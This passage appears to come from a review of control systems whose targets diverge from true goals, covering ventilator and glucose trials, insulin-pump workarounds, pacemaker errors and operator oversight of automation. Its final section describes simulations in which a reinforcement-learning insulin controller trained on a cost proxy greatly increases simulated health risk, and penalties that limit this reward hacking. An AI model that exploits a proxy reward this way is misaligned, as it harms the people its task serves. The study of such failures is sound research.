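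They do not refute it either. Patients who had already died of a rhythm disturbance were missing from the later counts. Recording a single night every few months could also easily miss a rare event. More than half of the patients had implanted heart devices that might have filled this gap, but nobody had systematically collected the rhythm data from these devices. The researchers also planned this analysis only after the trial had begun, and 141 patients is a small sample for detecting a difference in sudden deaths.

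### ADVENT-HF and a different device

A second large trial, ADVENT-HF, was already running when the SERVE-HF results came out. It enrolled 731 patients at 49 hospitals in nine countries, 533 with mainly obstructive apnoea and 198 with mainly central apnoea (Bradley, Logan and colleagues, *Adaptive servo-ventilation for sleep-disordered breathing in patients with heart failure*).

The machines were made by a different manufacturer, Philips, and followed a newer rule. They responded to the peak airflow of each breath, whereas the SERVE-HF machine responded to the total volume of air per minute. They could also automatically adjust the pressure for breathing out to keep the throat open. The default pressure for breathing out was 4 cm, and the minimum support was zero, so a patient who was breathing enough might receive only 4 cm when breathing in, half the minimum in SERVE-HF. In practice, patients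 with central apnoea received about 1.6 cm less support than in SERVE-HF, while the pressure for breathing out was similar.

These machines also met their target, reducing apnoea events from about 43 an hour to between 2.8 and 3.7. Over an average of 3.6 years, they had no significant effect on the primary endpoint, which combined death, cardiovascular hospital admission and certain rhythm problems (hazard ratio 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.77–1.18), or on deaths alone (0.89, 0.66–1.21). Among patients with central apnoea, 25 of 92 with the machine died, compared with 36 of 106 without it (0.74, 0.44–1.23).

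The patients did sleep better, waking less often and spending more time in deep sleep, and they reported slightly better quality of life. They knew whether they had a machine, which may have influenced their answers, but overnight recordings confirmed the change in sleep after one month. Counting apnoea events therefore seems a reasonable way to judge how well patients sleep, but not how likely they are to survive.

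ADVENT-HF found no sign of increased deaths, although its machines left even fewer pauses than the SERVE-HF machine did. This suggests that fewer pauses are not harmful in themselves, but the evidence is weak because the trial had planned for 430 patients with central apnoea and recruited 198. The authorities in Germany and France stopped recruitment of such patients after the SERVE-HF warning, and referrals fell elsewhere. The pandemic then halted enrolment, and in June 2021 Philips recalled the machines because their soundproofing material could disintegrate.

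The confidence intervals for the two central apnoea results, 1.28 and 0.74, overlap between 1.06 and 1.23, so a modest harm of, say, 15% would fit both trials. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives about a one in twenty chance of a gap this wide if the two machines had the same effect. This is suggestive evidence that their effects differ, but it is weaker than the seemingly opposite results suggest.

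Even if the difference between the trials is real, the machines may not have caused it. Patients in ADVENT-HF were somewhat younger and much less ill than those in SERVE-HF. About a quarter of those with central apnoea were in the two most severe classes of heart failure symptoms, compared with most patients in SERVE-HF. A central laboratory also chose the pressure settings in ADVENT-HF. Bradley and colleagues favour the machines as the explanation, partly because the sickest patients in their central apnoea group fared no worse on ASV than the others. But that group had only 198 patients, too few to compare subgroups with much confidence, and Philips supplied the machines and part of the funding. The researchers say their trial cannot settle whether the two types of machine differ in their effect on mortality.

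Lower pressure and less over-ventilation remain the most plausible reasons for the better result, since both follow from the changed settings. ADVENT-HF changed the pressures, the measured quantity and the automatic adjustment together, so it cannot separate their effects. A trial could isolate the effect of minimum support by randomly assigning similar patients on the same machine to a minimum of 0 or 3 cm H2O. An ethics committee might well refuse such a trial, given what happened in SERVE-HF.

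### A tighter glucose range in intensive care

SERVE-HF compared patients who were given a machine with patients who weren't. Other trials have compared two targets for the same treatment, which tests the choice of target more directly. The largest well-known example is NICE-SUGAR (2009), which tested two blood glucose ranges in 6,104 intensive care patients, mainly in Australia, New Zealand and Canada.

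Critically ill people often have high blood glucose, and those with higher levels die more often. A trial in Leuven, Belgium, found that keeping glucose in the normal range saved lives among surgical patients. The later NICE-SUGAR trial gave one group a target range of 81 to 108 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). In the other group, staff gave insulin only if glucose exceeded 180 mg/dL, and reduced and then stopped it if glucose fell below 144. Nurses adjusted the insulin with the help of a computerised algorithm, so control was not fully automated. The two groups differed mainly in their glucose targets.

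Within 90 days, 27.5% of the tight-range group had died, compared with 24.9% of the looser-range group, or about one extra death for every 38 patients. Dangerously low glucose, 40 mg/dL or less, occurred in 6.8% of the tight-range group and 0.5% of the looser-range group.

The tight range left little room for error. Its lower end was 41 mg/dL above the danger level, while staff in the other group began to withdraw insulin more than 100 mg/dL above that level. Chemical engineers call this kind of margin a back-off and would say the tight range's was too small. A reading just below a target range also counts as the same miss as one just above it, although low glucose can quickly injure the brain and moderately high glucose usually cannot.

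Low glucose is an obvious possible cause of the extra deaths, but the trial did not establish this, and very sick patients are both more prone to low glucose and more likely to die anyway. NICE-SUGAR is also not quite a strict case of goal divergence, because staff moved glucose towards the target without fully reaching it. The tight-range group averaged about 115 mg/dL, above the top of its range. The result is therefore evidence against pursuing that range with the methods available at the time. A controller that could hold glucose at 95 mg/dL without ever letting it drop to 40 might do better, or at least do no harm.

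### Automated insulin in pregnancy

A tight glucose range is easier to justify in pregnancy, because high glucose in the mother raises the risk of complications for the baby. Guidelines therefore recommend 63 to 140 mg/dL for pregnant women with type 1 diabetes, compared with 70 to 180 for most other adults. Manufacturers designed many automated insulin systems for the wider range and limited how low users could set the target.

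Three randomised trials tested different systems against standard insulin treatment with continuous glucose monitoring. All three measured the share of time women's glucose was in the pregnancy range. The figures in the last column are adjusted for differences between the groups at the start.

| Trial | Lowest target the system allowed (mg/dL) | Women | Time in range, automated | Time in range, standard | Adjusted difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
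|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AiDAPT (2023) | About 80 | 124 | 68.2% | 55.6% | 10.5 (7.0 to 14.0) |
| CRISTAL (2024) | 100 | 95 | 66.5% | 63.2% | 1.9 (−0.8 to 4.6) |
| CIRCUIT (2025) | 112.5 to 120, a range | About 90 | 65.4% | 50.3% | 12.5 (9.5 to 15.6) |

The different results of AiDAPT and CRISTAL seem to follow from the glucose targets their systems allowed. In AiDAPT, women using a system that accepted a pregnancy-level target spent about two and a half more hours a day in range. CRISTAL tested a system that could not be set below 100 mg/dL, and the trial missed its primary endpoint.

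A plausible explanation is that glucose rises sharply after meals. A setpoint of 100 mg/dL is almost exactly in the middle of the pregnancy range and would work well with a perfect controller. But if a meal adds 50 mg/dL, a woman at 100 goes to 150 and leaves the range, while a woman at 85 peaks at 135 and stays inside it. The lower setpoint leaves more room for these rises but less room before glucose falls below the range.

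CIRCUIT complicates this account. Its system had no pregnancy setting and used a higher target than the one in CRISTAL, yet it produced the largest gain of the three, so a low target can't be necessary for a large gain.

Differences in the women's glucose control at the start explain much of the pattern. In CRISTAL, average HbA1c, a blood measure of glucose over the previous two to three months, was already 6.5% at the start, compared with 7.7% in AiDAPT. The women in CRISTAL were managing well without automation, so the device had little to improve. The three automated groups finished within three percentage points of one another, while the standard groups ranged from 50.3% to 63.2%, so most of the difference between the trials comes from the women who didn't have the device.

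CRISTAL's secondary results also suggest that its target did not prevent all benefit. Overnight, when there are no meals to cover, the automated group spent 6.6 percentage points more time in range than the standard group. Over the whole day, it spent less time below range.

The target may still have mattered. The automated groups' results fall in the expected order, with the best results in the group whose system offered the lowest target, although differences of one or two points between separate trials could easily be chance. The systems also calculated doses differently, and clinics gave different levels of support. Some users get around a fixed target by entering carbohydrates they have not eaten, so the displayed setting is an unreliable guide to the target in practice.

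To isolate the effect of the setpoint, researchers would have to give every woman the same system and randomly assign her a setpoint of, say, 85 or 100. Simulated insulin controllers make that comparison easy, but only on virtual patients. Measuring the babies' health would also require a far larger trial than AiDAPT, CRISTAL or CIRCUIT. Each had time in range as its primary endpoint and included about a hundred women, too few to detect a change in rare birth complications.

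## Studies of operators and patients: workarounds, overrides and mistaken modes

Some people with diabetes enter food they have not eaten to get more insulin from a pump. This is a workaround, a false or indirect input that makes a controller do what its settings do not allow. Such entries are useful evidence that the user and the device have different goals, since a person who regularly gives a device false numbers probably wants something other than what it is doing.

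### Entering food that nobody ate

Most automated insulin systems still need the user to announce meals. The user enters the grams of carbohydrate, and the pump gives a dose at once, because insulin acts too slowly for the pump to wait until glucose rises.

Suppose a pump's settings assume that one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL or covers 10 g of carbohydrate, which would raise glucose by the same amount. A woman's glucose is 140 and her target is 100, so the pump would give one unit. But she is in the week before her period, when she knows insulin works poorly for her, so she enters 10 g of carbohydrate that she has not eaten and receives two units.

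| Case | Effect of food (mg/dL) | Effect of two units (mg/dL) | Resulting glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump's calculation | +40 | −80 | 100 |
| Insulin works half as well as usual | 0 | −40 | 100 |
| Insulin works as usual | 0 | −80 | 60 |

The false entry produces the result she wanted if she is right about her body, but if she is wrong, her glucose falls low enough that she needs sugar promptly. The pump is also slower to cut her insulin, possibly too late, because its algorithm still predicts that 10 g of food will raise her glucose.

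For *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle* (2022), Mewes, Wäldchen and colleagues interviewed twelve women aged 24 to 56 who used open-source systems, in which software published by volunteers controls a commercial insulin pump. Ten regularly changed their settings over the menstrual cycle, and some needed up to 35% more insulin after ovulation. Nine used built-in functions that scale all the dosing settings together. Two also entered false carbohydrates, which one said made the system react a little more aggressively.

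Open-source systems let their users change almost everything, so a locked setting can't be the whole explanation. The woman who described the effect had first tried changing her whole profile of settings, without success. Another participant recorded the first day of her period in the field for the age of her insulin, so she could see it next to her glucose readings. That entry was false too, but she made it to keep a record, not to change a dose.

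Mewes and colleagues recruited participants through social media, including support groups for users of these systems, so their figure of two out of twelve can't be used to estimate how common false entries are. The interviews do show why people make them.

Users in the CRISTAL pregnancy trial followed advice to make false entries in their insulin pumps. The pump, Medtronic's MiniMed 780G, had a minimum glucose target of 100 mg/dL and did not let users override the dose it calculated for a meal. Users could ask for more insulin per gram of carbohydrate, but the algorithm could subtract insulin again. *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* (Chillakanti, Young and colleagues, 2024) reports that users were therefore advised to enter more carbohydrates than they were eating. Of the seven systems the paper compares, three allow users to override a calculated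 dose and four, including the 780G, do not.

That advice is stronger evidence of a poor fit than one patient's habit, because it was given to users of the system as a group. Because of it, CRISTAL also tested the pump together with the workaround. A doctor who later reads the pump's records will find entries for food that nobody ate, and will have trouble working out how much insulin the real meals required.

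### Boost and Ease-off

CamAPS FX, the system used in the AiDAPT pregnancy trial, has an official function for the same purpose, called Boost. When a user switches it on, the algorithm assumes that insulin needs are about 35% higher than usual. Ease-off does the reverse by raising the glucose target and reducing delivery, and it stops insulin altogether if glucose drops below 126 mg/dL.

| | False carbohydrate entry | Boost |
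|---|---|---|
| Information the algorithm receives | Food is about to raise glucose | Insulin needs are higher than usual |
| Response when glucose falls | May cut insulin late, because it still expects food to act | Cuts insulin as glucose falls |
| When it ends | When the algorithm counts the food as absorbed | At the target glucose, or earlier if the user's chosen time runs out |
| Record for the doctor | A meal that did not happen | A period of Boost |

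Ware, Wilinska and colleagues (2022), in *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm*, reviewed eight weeks of data from 143 people aged 1 to 80 in four trials. They analysed the 76 who had at least ten days with Boost, the user-initiated intensification, and at least ten without. So more than half of the participants (or their parents) had wanted a stronger response on at least ten of the 56 days. This system's glucose target is adjustable, so a fixed target does not explain the demand.

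Glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 3.18% of the time on Boost days and 3.28% on other days. The upper limit of the confidence interval is an increase of 0.07 percentage points, or about one minute a day. Average glucose was about 15 mg/dL higher on Boost days, and glucose was in the target range 69% of the time, compared with 79% on other days.

Boost probably didn't cause the high glucose, since people switch it on when their glucose is already high. But this also weakens the evidence that Boost is safe. Average glucose was 15 mg/dL higher on days with Boost, so one might expect fewer lows on those days. The number of lows was equal, so Boost could have caused a few extra. However, glucose also varied more on those days, which would lead one to expect more lows. The analysis counted by calendar day, so if someone used Boost at 11 p.m. and had a low at 1 a.m., the low counted towards the next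 day.

Royston, Boughton and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Ultra-Rapid Insulin on Boost and Ease-Off*, give more detail from two trials with 25 and 26 adults. Participants typically used Boost two or three times a week for a little over an hour. They started it at an average glucose of 218 to 243 mg/dL, depending on the type of insulin. Glucose had fallen by only 14 to 27 mg/dL after one hour and by 43 to 66 mg/dL after two.

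They used Ease-off about as often. Glucose was 106 to 113 mg/dL when Ease-off started and had risen by 40 to 48 mg/dL two hours later. While Ease-off was on, glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 5 to 10% of the time, several times the usual share, presumably because people used it when they expected low glucose.

The two trials compared types of insulin, and all participants had both functions. High glucose tends to come down under automatic control anyway, so it is unclear from the figures how much Boost added. To measure that, researchers would have to let the button work on some randomly chosen occasions and do nothing on others.

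### Exercise and automatic mode

People often need less insulin when they exercise. Users of the 780G pump can set a temporary target of 150 mg/dL, ideally one to two hours before they start, so that less insulin is active in the body. For *Physical activity and hybrid closed loop technology in adults*, Hjortdahl, Årsand and Joakimsen (2026) interviewed five adults in Norway who used this pump and exercised at least once a week.

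Participants often found planning difficult. Someone visiting friends, for example, does not know an hour ahead when they will cycle home. Several participants found the temporary target too weak even when they set it in time. One wanted a lower target during exercise instead, to be sure of getting enough insulin.

Some participants worked around the pump by switching it to manual mode or taking it off. Others ate without entering the food in the pump, the reverse of entering carbohydrates they had not eaten. This avoided a meal dose just before or during exercise, but their glucose was often too high afterwards. Some ate because the pump had suspended insulin for so long that they felt unwell, and it would not deliver more until their glucose rose.

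Changes in routine also caused problems. One participant moved to a more physical job, but the pump kept dosing for the old one. The participant's glucose fell too low three or four times a day until they turned automatic mode off. Health staff also advised others to use manual mode until the pump had adapted.

Several participants wanted to overrule the pump when they were sure they needed more insulin. One would have done so "even if I had to sign a document saying I took responsibility", and expected better long-term glucose levels as a result.

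That expectation is untested. Manual doses can overshoot, as Ware and colleagues point out, and manufacturers have to consider users who would misjudge them. The five participants all had higher education and fairly good glucose control, so they may be better than most people at overruling a pump. Hjortdahl and colleagues also note that people who had struggled with exercise may have been more likely to volunteer.

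### Fifty-nine overrides in 3,285 recommendations

Nurses in two intensive care units could change the insulin rate that a device recommended, a power these pump users wanted, but they rarely did. Amrein, Kachel and colleagues (2014), in *Glucose control in intensive care*, tested the bedside device in 40 patients in Graz and Zurich, for an average of 6.5 days each. The research team included staff of the manufacturer, B. Braun. A nurse measured the patient's glucose and entered it, and the device recommended an insulin rate and a time for the next measurement. The nurse then confirmed or changed the rate.

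Nurses changed 59 of 3,285 recommendations (1.8%), or roughly one for every four or five days that a patient spent on the device. They may have changed so few because they agreed with the device or because they deferred to it.

Glucose was in the target range of 79 to 150 mg/dL 88% of the time, which is consistent with nurses agreeing with the doses. But the count would not show whether a nurse disagreed and confirmed the dose anyway. Similarly, the staff at Sayano-Shushenskaya did not object when the controller put a turbine in its rough zone, but that does not show whether they agreed.

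In a questionnaire, 21 of 33 nurses in Graz said they trusted the device completely, compared with 2 of 18 in Zurich. Yet the override rates at the two hospitals did not differ significantly. If nurses had overridden the device whenever they doubted it, Zurich would probably have had many more overrides.

This is weak evidence of deference. Only about half of the nurses returned the questionnaire, and a dedicated study nurse ran the device in Zurich during the day, so the nurses who doubted it may not have been the ones who confirmed most of the doses. Nurses in a trial also know that researchers will read the log. In a better test, nurses would write down the dose they would choose before the device displays its recommendation.

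When nurses overrode the device's recommendation, they lowered the dose 54 times and raised it 5 times. In one case they set 5 units an hour instead of the recommended 15. If they had only been correcting random errors, the changes should have been more evenly split. They seem to have given more weight to the danger of low glucose than the algorithm did, which is reasonable.

The study's one severe low occurred without an override. A patient's glucose was 117 mg/dL, and the device recommended continuing insulin at 6.4 units an hour and measuring again after four hours. After 90 minutes an uneasy nurse measured it early and found 81, but did not enter the reading. At that rate, glucose would have fallen below 70 within half an hour. The pump delivered another 16 units over the next two and a half hours, and the next measurement was 38.

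Amrein and colleagues think the algorithm would almost certainly have stopped the insulin if it had received the reading of 81. They attribute the low blood sugar mainly to the four-hour interval, which the device had suggested. The nurse was right to doubt that interval, but didn't change the dose or enter the reading that would have allowed the device to correct it. In a count of overrides, those four hours would appear as perfect compliance.

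### Pacemakers that estimate effort from breathing

A controller can also act on false information that nobody meant to give it. Some people's hearts do not speed up enough during exercise, which leaves them tired and short of breath. A rate-responsive pacemaker raises its pacing rate when a sensor indicates that the body needs more oxygen. *Rate-Responsive Cardiac Pacing* (Świerżyńska, Oręziak and colleagues, 2023) describes several types of sensor, including one that measures the chest's electrical impedance, its opposition to a small alternating current.

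The pacemaker measures electrical impedance between its case, usually below the collarbone, and the tip of the wire in the heart. Air conducts poorly, so impedance rises as the lungs fill and falls as they empty. From the size and frequency of these swings, the pacemaker estimates how much air the patient breathes each minute. In people with a normal heartbeat, that volume rises with heart rate, so it is a sensible guide to how fast the heart should beat.

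As a made-up example, suppose the pacemaker follows the rule

$$\text{rate} = 60 + 2.5 \times (\text{litres breathed per minute} - 6)$$

with a lower limit of 60 beats a minute and an upper limit of 120. A patient who breathes 6 litres a minute at rest gets 60 beats. Climbing stairs and breathing 22 litres, the same patient gets 100.

When the patient is unconscious on a ventilator that moves 14 litres of air a minute, breathing no longer reflects effort, but the pacemaker's rule still gives 80 beats a minute. This is goal divergence in the strict sense, because everything works as specified and the faster pacing serves no purpose.

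Other equipment can make impedance an unreliable measure of breathing. Many bedside monitors count breaths by passing a small current through the chest, and a pacemaker may pick it up. Świerżyńska and colleagues cite reports of wrong pacing rates with ventilators and heart monitors, and during ultrasound examinations with a probe in the gullet. Such case reports show that the problem occurs, but not how often, because doctors rarely write up patients whose pacemakers worked normally.

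A common remedy is to add an accelerometer to sense movement. By itself, it can register a bumpy road or a horse ride as exertion. Used as a cross-check, it lets the pacemaker speed up only when the patient is both breathing harder and moving. That would prevent the false alarm on the ventilator, but it might also hold the rate down for someone pedalling a stationary bicycle, who breathes hard while the chest stays fairly still. According to Świerżyńska and colleagues, findings conflict on whether two sensors improve patients' capacity for exercise.

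### The wound pump and the magnet

*Underrecognized Interaction Between PICO Dressings and Pacemakers* (Caldecott and Laffey, 2026) describes an 81-year-old man in Galway, Ireland, who was recovering in hospital from bowel surgery. His pacemaker was set to 60 beats a minute, but overnight his heart rate rose to exactly 100 and stayed there. He felt nothing unusual, and the on-call cardiology team advised waiting until morning.

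Staff then noticed that the small pump drawing fluid from the wound dressing on his abdomen was resting on his chest, directly over the pacemaker. When they moved the pump to the foot of the bed, his heart rate immediately returned to 60. A check the next day found the pacemaker working normally.

The likely cause was a magnet inside the pump. Pacemakers contain a magnetic switch, which doctors use deliberately for testing and safety. A strong enough magnet puts the pacemaker into magnet mode, in which it paces at a fixed rate regardless of the heart's own beats. That rate is 100 beats per minute in pacemakers from two large manufacturers and 85 in those from a third.

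Caldecott and Laffey rule out a rate-response sensor because the pacemaker's programming did not include that function. Electrical interference would normally have made the pacing stop or become irregular, but this patient's rate was steady. Their explanation is convincing, although they did not measure the pump's magnetic field, learn the pacemaker's model, or put the pump back to see whether the rate would rise again.

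The manufacturer advises keeping the pump at least 10 cm from pacemakers. But staff generally do not know that the pump contains a magnet, and they place it wherever the tube reaches.

The pacemaker met the target of its mode exactly, but nobody had chosen that mode, so the case falls outside the strict definition of goal divergence. The pacemaker also did not display its mode at the bedside, so staff had to infer what it was doing from the heart rate on the monitor alone.

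### Mode errors

In a mode error, a person acts as if a controller were in one mode when it is in another. In the steam plant described earlier, an opening steam valve indicates a need for power in turbine-driven mode but excess pressure in boiler-driven mode. An operator who mistakes the mode will misread the plant's condition and may respond to a problem that does not exist.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied this problem among airline pilots in the 1990s. They used the term "automation surprise" for when an automatic system does something its crew did not expect, or fails to do something they expected. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), they argued that the risk grows when a system can change modes without a command from the person in charge. The magnet caused this kind of change.

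Jodi Obradovich and Woods found similar problems in medicine when they studied an infusion pump that women with high-risk pregnancies used at home to prevent early labour (*Users as Designers*, 1996). The pump was prone to mode errors and its alarms were ambiguous, and its users devised their own ways of coping.

Insulin pumps have the same weakness whenever users switch between automatic and manual mode. If one of the Norwegian interviewees turned automatic mode off for a run and forgot to turn it back on, the pump would keep delivering insulin at its fixed rate overnight, even as glucose fell. None of the five described this, but people who switch to manual mode more often because of a poor target have more chances to make that mistake.

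### Bainbridge on supervising automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people supervise automatic systems badly even when they are competent and willing. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who must then watch the system and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance showing that people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Asking operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

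Taking over from an automated system is hard because skills fade without practice. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who steps in during an emergency has no time for this, and the plant is probably in an unusual state.

A company installs a computer to weigh more factors, faster, than a person can, so the operator cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Similarly, the intensive care nurses could judge whether 15 units an hour seemed too much but could not repeat the algorithm's calculation at the bedside.

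Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. Suppose a tank springs a leak that grows by 1 litre a minute every hour, and a controller holds the water level constant by opening the supply valve. If the valve has 20 litres a minute in reserve, the level stays constant for 20 hours and then starts to fall, by which time the valve is fully open and the leak has reached 20 litres a minute. An operator who watches only the water level gets no warning before then. Bainbridge recommended that the automatic system also monitor unusual movements, which here would mean an alarm on the valve's position.

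She mentions one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She reads this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, because operators want to know that they can take over and supervision alone gives them no practice. The operators might also have been working around the automatic system because they disliked what it was doing, but she doesn't say.

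In her paper, she argues from other people's experiments and reports no new ones. It has still been very influential. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows her title, Strauch counted about 1,800 scholarly works citing her paper by late 2016. He also describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people noticed system failures better when controlling the system by hand than when monitoring an automatic one. The result supports her account of monitoring, though a laboratory task is much simpler than running a power plant.

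### Showing operators what the automation is doing

Bainbridge advised that if operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, it should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even at some cost in efficiency. Researchers now call a related idea automation transparency. One common scheme has three levels, which an insulin pump could display as follows:

| Information | Example on the pump's screen |
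|---|---|
| What the controller is doing, and its goal | Insulin paused; target 100 mg/dL |
| Why | Glucose is 95 and falling; 10 g of carbohydrate still to absorb |
| What it expects next | Glucose of 105 in 30 minutes |

A user who had entered 10 g of imaginary food would immediately see that the forecast was too high. A nurse could also see that a four-hour interval was based on an old reading.

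Some of the most realistic experiments come from the Halden Reactor Project, an international nuclear power research programme in Norway whose simulators reproduce plant behaviour and control room work in detail. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) lists the project's studies of automation from 1997 onwards, on subjects such as trust, automated procedures and teamwork. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (2020), Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe argue that nuclear plants can gain the savings and safety expected from automation only if operators can understand and predict its behaviour.

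Tests of displays that reveal what automation is doing have had mixed results. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that such displays improved people's performance with component-level automation, which controls individual pieces of equipment. They did not find this benefit in their third experiment, which tested automation that takes over the steps of an operating procedure. They advise caution in applying the transparency principle to automation that acts more like an independent agent.

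One possible reason is that a program working through a procedure takes more explanation on a screen than a valve controller does. A valve controller has one setpoint and one action, which fit beside the valve's symbol. The program has a place in a sequence, conditions for moving on, and reasons for each step. Showing all of this gives operators more to read when they most need to look at the plant. The experiment does not establish that this was the cause, and a different display might have worked.

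A separate Halden result challenges part of the theory that grew out of Bainbridge's work. According to a well-known model, more automation improves performance on routine work but makes people do worse when the automation fails. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested this with expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. In a reply to a critic, Jamieson and Skraaning write that twenty years of such studies have shown that human-factors models are of little use for predicting performance.

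This is a serious objection to the model, because the evidence for it comes largely from simpler tasks. It is a weaker objection to Bainbridge, who was concerned with skills that fade over months or years of disuse. A simulator session lasts hours, and participants usually arrive with their skills intact and expect something to go wrong. Because professional nuclear operators are scarce, such experiments also tend to be small and may miss a real effect. Simulators can present only faults that somebody has thought of, and a display designed around those faults may omit the reading that operators need for a different fault.

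## Simulation experiments: controllers that learn from a reward

Simulations let researchers run experiments that would be impossible or unethical in reality, such as rerunning the night at Sayano-Shushenskaya with a different power target or giving patients an insulin controller that is expected to fail. Researchers write both a proxy reward and the true reward, and the controller learns only from the proxy. The program can calculate both at every step, so researchers can measure the gap between them. They can also change the reward and repeat the experiment with the same simulated patient or plant.

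### An insulin controller rewarded for low cost

Several research groups have used the same test case, an insulin controller for simulated people with type 1 diabetes. The simulator extends one that the US Food and Drug Administration approved. In 2022, Pan and colleagues based the true reward on the patient's costs. Laidlaw and colleagues based it on health risk and used saving money as the proxy. Later work in 2025 and 2026 also based the true reward on health risk.

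The reference policy was a copy of a PID controller. In the situations it produced, cost and health risk tended to rise and fall together, perhaps because a patient whose glucose is already near normal needs less insulin, so the proxy looked reasonable on past data. The table gives the median true reward from five training runs, in thousands. All values are negative, and those closer to zero mean less risk.

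| Controller | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy reward alone | −599.0 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

The controller trained to save money produced more than eight times the health risk of the policy it replaced. It mostly ended up in situations with a high proxy reward and a low true reward, which the reference policy hardly ever reached. The five runs differed very little, so one unlucky training session does not explain the result. With the right reward, the same learning method did better than the PID copy (third row), so the method was not too weak to dose insulin well.

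Nobody would sell an insulin pump designed mainly to save insulin, so the experiment can't show how likely such a mistake is. But it is useful for testing remedies. Because the divergence is known and severe, researchers can see how much of the damage each remedy prevents.

### Rebuilding the reward for the Industrial Benchmark

Gu and colleagues ran into a faulty reward before they could start their own experiment. In the Industrial Benchmark, the simulated machine described earlier, the controller must raise an output to a setpoint, for example from 50 to 70. It has three actions: velocity, which drives the output; gain, which sets how strongly the machine responds; and shift, which adjusts an internal calibration. The standard reward has no term for the setpoint and encourages inaction.

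A reward based on the error alone has the opposite fault. It puts no price on effort, so a controller may swing between full power and none. Gu and colleagues take both criticisms from earlier work and did not test either reward themselves. Their own reward combines error, energy consumption and wear:

$$R = -\left[1.0\left(\frac{\text{setpoint}-\text{output}}{10}\right)^2 + 0.005\,(\text{consumption}) + 0.005\,(\text{wear})\right]$$

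The scaling matters because the raw numbers differ greatly in size. With an output of 50 and a consumption of 400, the error lowers the reward by 4 points and the consumption lowers it by 2. At an output of 69, the error lowers it by only 0.01. The error term therefore dominates far from the setpoint, while energy and wear dominate close to it. This could leave a small permanent error. If each extra unit of output raised consumption by 4, for example, the reward would be highest at an output of 69, not at the setpoint of 70.

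Gu and colleagues trained three learning algorithms 50 times each on this reward and tested every resulting controller for 200 steps. They compared the best result with two PID controllers.

| Controller | Total reward |
|---|---|
| PID on velocity, with gain and shift at neutral | −291.56 |
| Best learned controller | −204.92 |
| PID on velocity, with gain and shift copied from the learned controller | −203.46 |

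The learned controller had set gain to its minimum and shift to its maximum. Copying those two values into a PID controller gave the same saving more reliably, since many of the learned controllers failed. One failed run drove the output to 100. At that output, the penalty for error alone is 9 points a step, whereas the best controllers lost about 1 point a step in total. That controller did badly on its own stated reward, so this was a training failure rather than goal divergence.

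Another of the three algorithms switched violently between extremes even with the rebuilt reward. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's tendency to overestimate extreme actions. Violent switching can therefore come from the training method as well as from a bad reward, and an engineer who sees it has reason to check both.

Both learned settings lie at the ends of their permitted ranges, so an engineer would have found them by trying the four combinations of extremes. The authors nevertheless present them as settings that a simple controller could not have discovered. The authors work for Liveline Technologies, which funded the study and develops AI for manufacturers. They judged every controller by the reward they had written, so the study shows how to build a workable reward but can't measure how far that reward departs from what a plant owner would want.

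### Staying close to a trusted policy

The insulin experiments allow that measurement. Laidlaw and colleagues trained controllers on the faulty proxy but subtracted a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The first term is the average proxy reward, $\chi^2$ measures the distance from the reference policy, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula for $\lambda$ follows from the paper's theorem on correlated proxies. The penalty can be weaker when the proxy tracks the true reward more closely under the reference policy.

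The distance can compare what the two policies do or where they end up. Language-model training usually compares actions, which is easy to calculate. Suppose a trusted policy gives 1.00 unit of insulin an hour, which holds a patient's glucose at 120 mg/dL, and a new policy gives 0.95, only 5% less. If each missing unit leaves glucose 40 mg/dL higher, glucose rises by 2 mg/dL an hour and reaches 200 after 40 hours. A penalty on the difference in actions stays small throughout, while a penalty on the difference in glucose levels grows every hour.

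To compare situations, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second neural network to classify samples as coming from the new policy or the reference policy. They used its outputs to estimate the ratio of each situation's frequency under the new policy to its frequency under the reference policy. They tried two formulas for distance. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual choice for language models, grows with the logarithm of this ratio, whereas $\chi^2$ grows with the ratio itself. A situation that becomes 1,000 times as common counts as about 7 under KL and about 1,000 under $\chi^2$.

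| What the penalty compares | True reward with KL (thousands) | True reward with χ² (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | −73.4 | −74.8 |
| Situations reached | −58.4 | −54.7 |
| Situations and actions together | −48.9 | −47.6 |

The penalties on actions prevented the disaster but did no better than the reference policy's −72.6. The best penalty on situations and actions achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. Whether the penalty compared actions alone or situations and actions together mattered far more here than its distance formula.

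The result varies by task. In a simulation of cars merging onto a highway, a penalty on actions did nearly as well as one on situations and actions together. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on actions can't guarantee an improvement in general, but such a penalty may still work where small differences in action don't accumulate.

Operators have to supply a policy they trust and many samples of the situations it leads to. They also have to set the strength of the penalty, which is harder. With the best kind of penalty, a strength of 0.01 gave the −47.6 in the table. A quarter of that strength gave −93.3 and five times that strength gave −113.3, both worse than the reference policy. A very strong penalty should reproduce the reference policy, so the −113.3 suggests that the training was imprecise.

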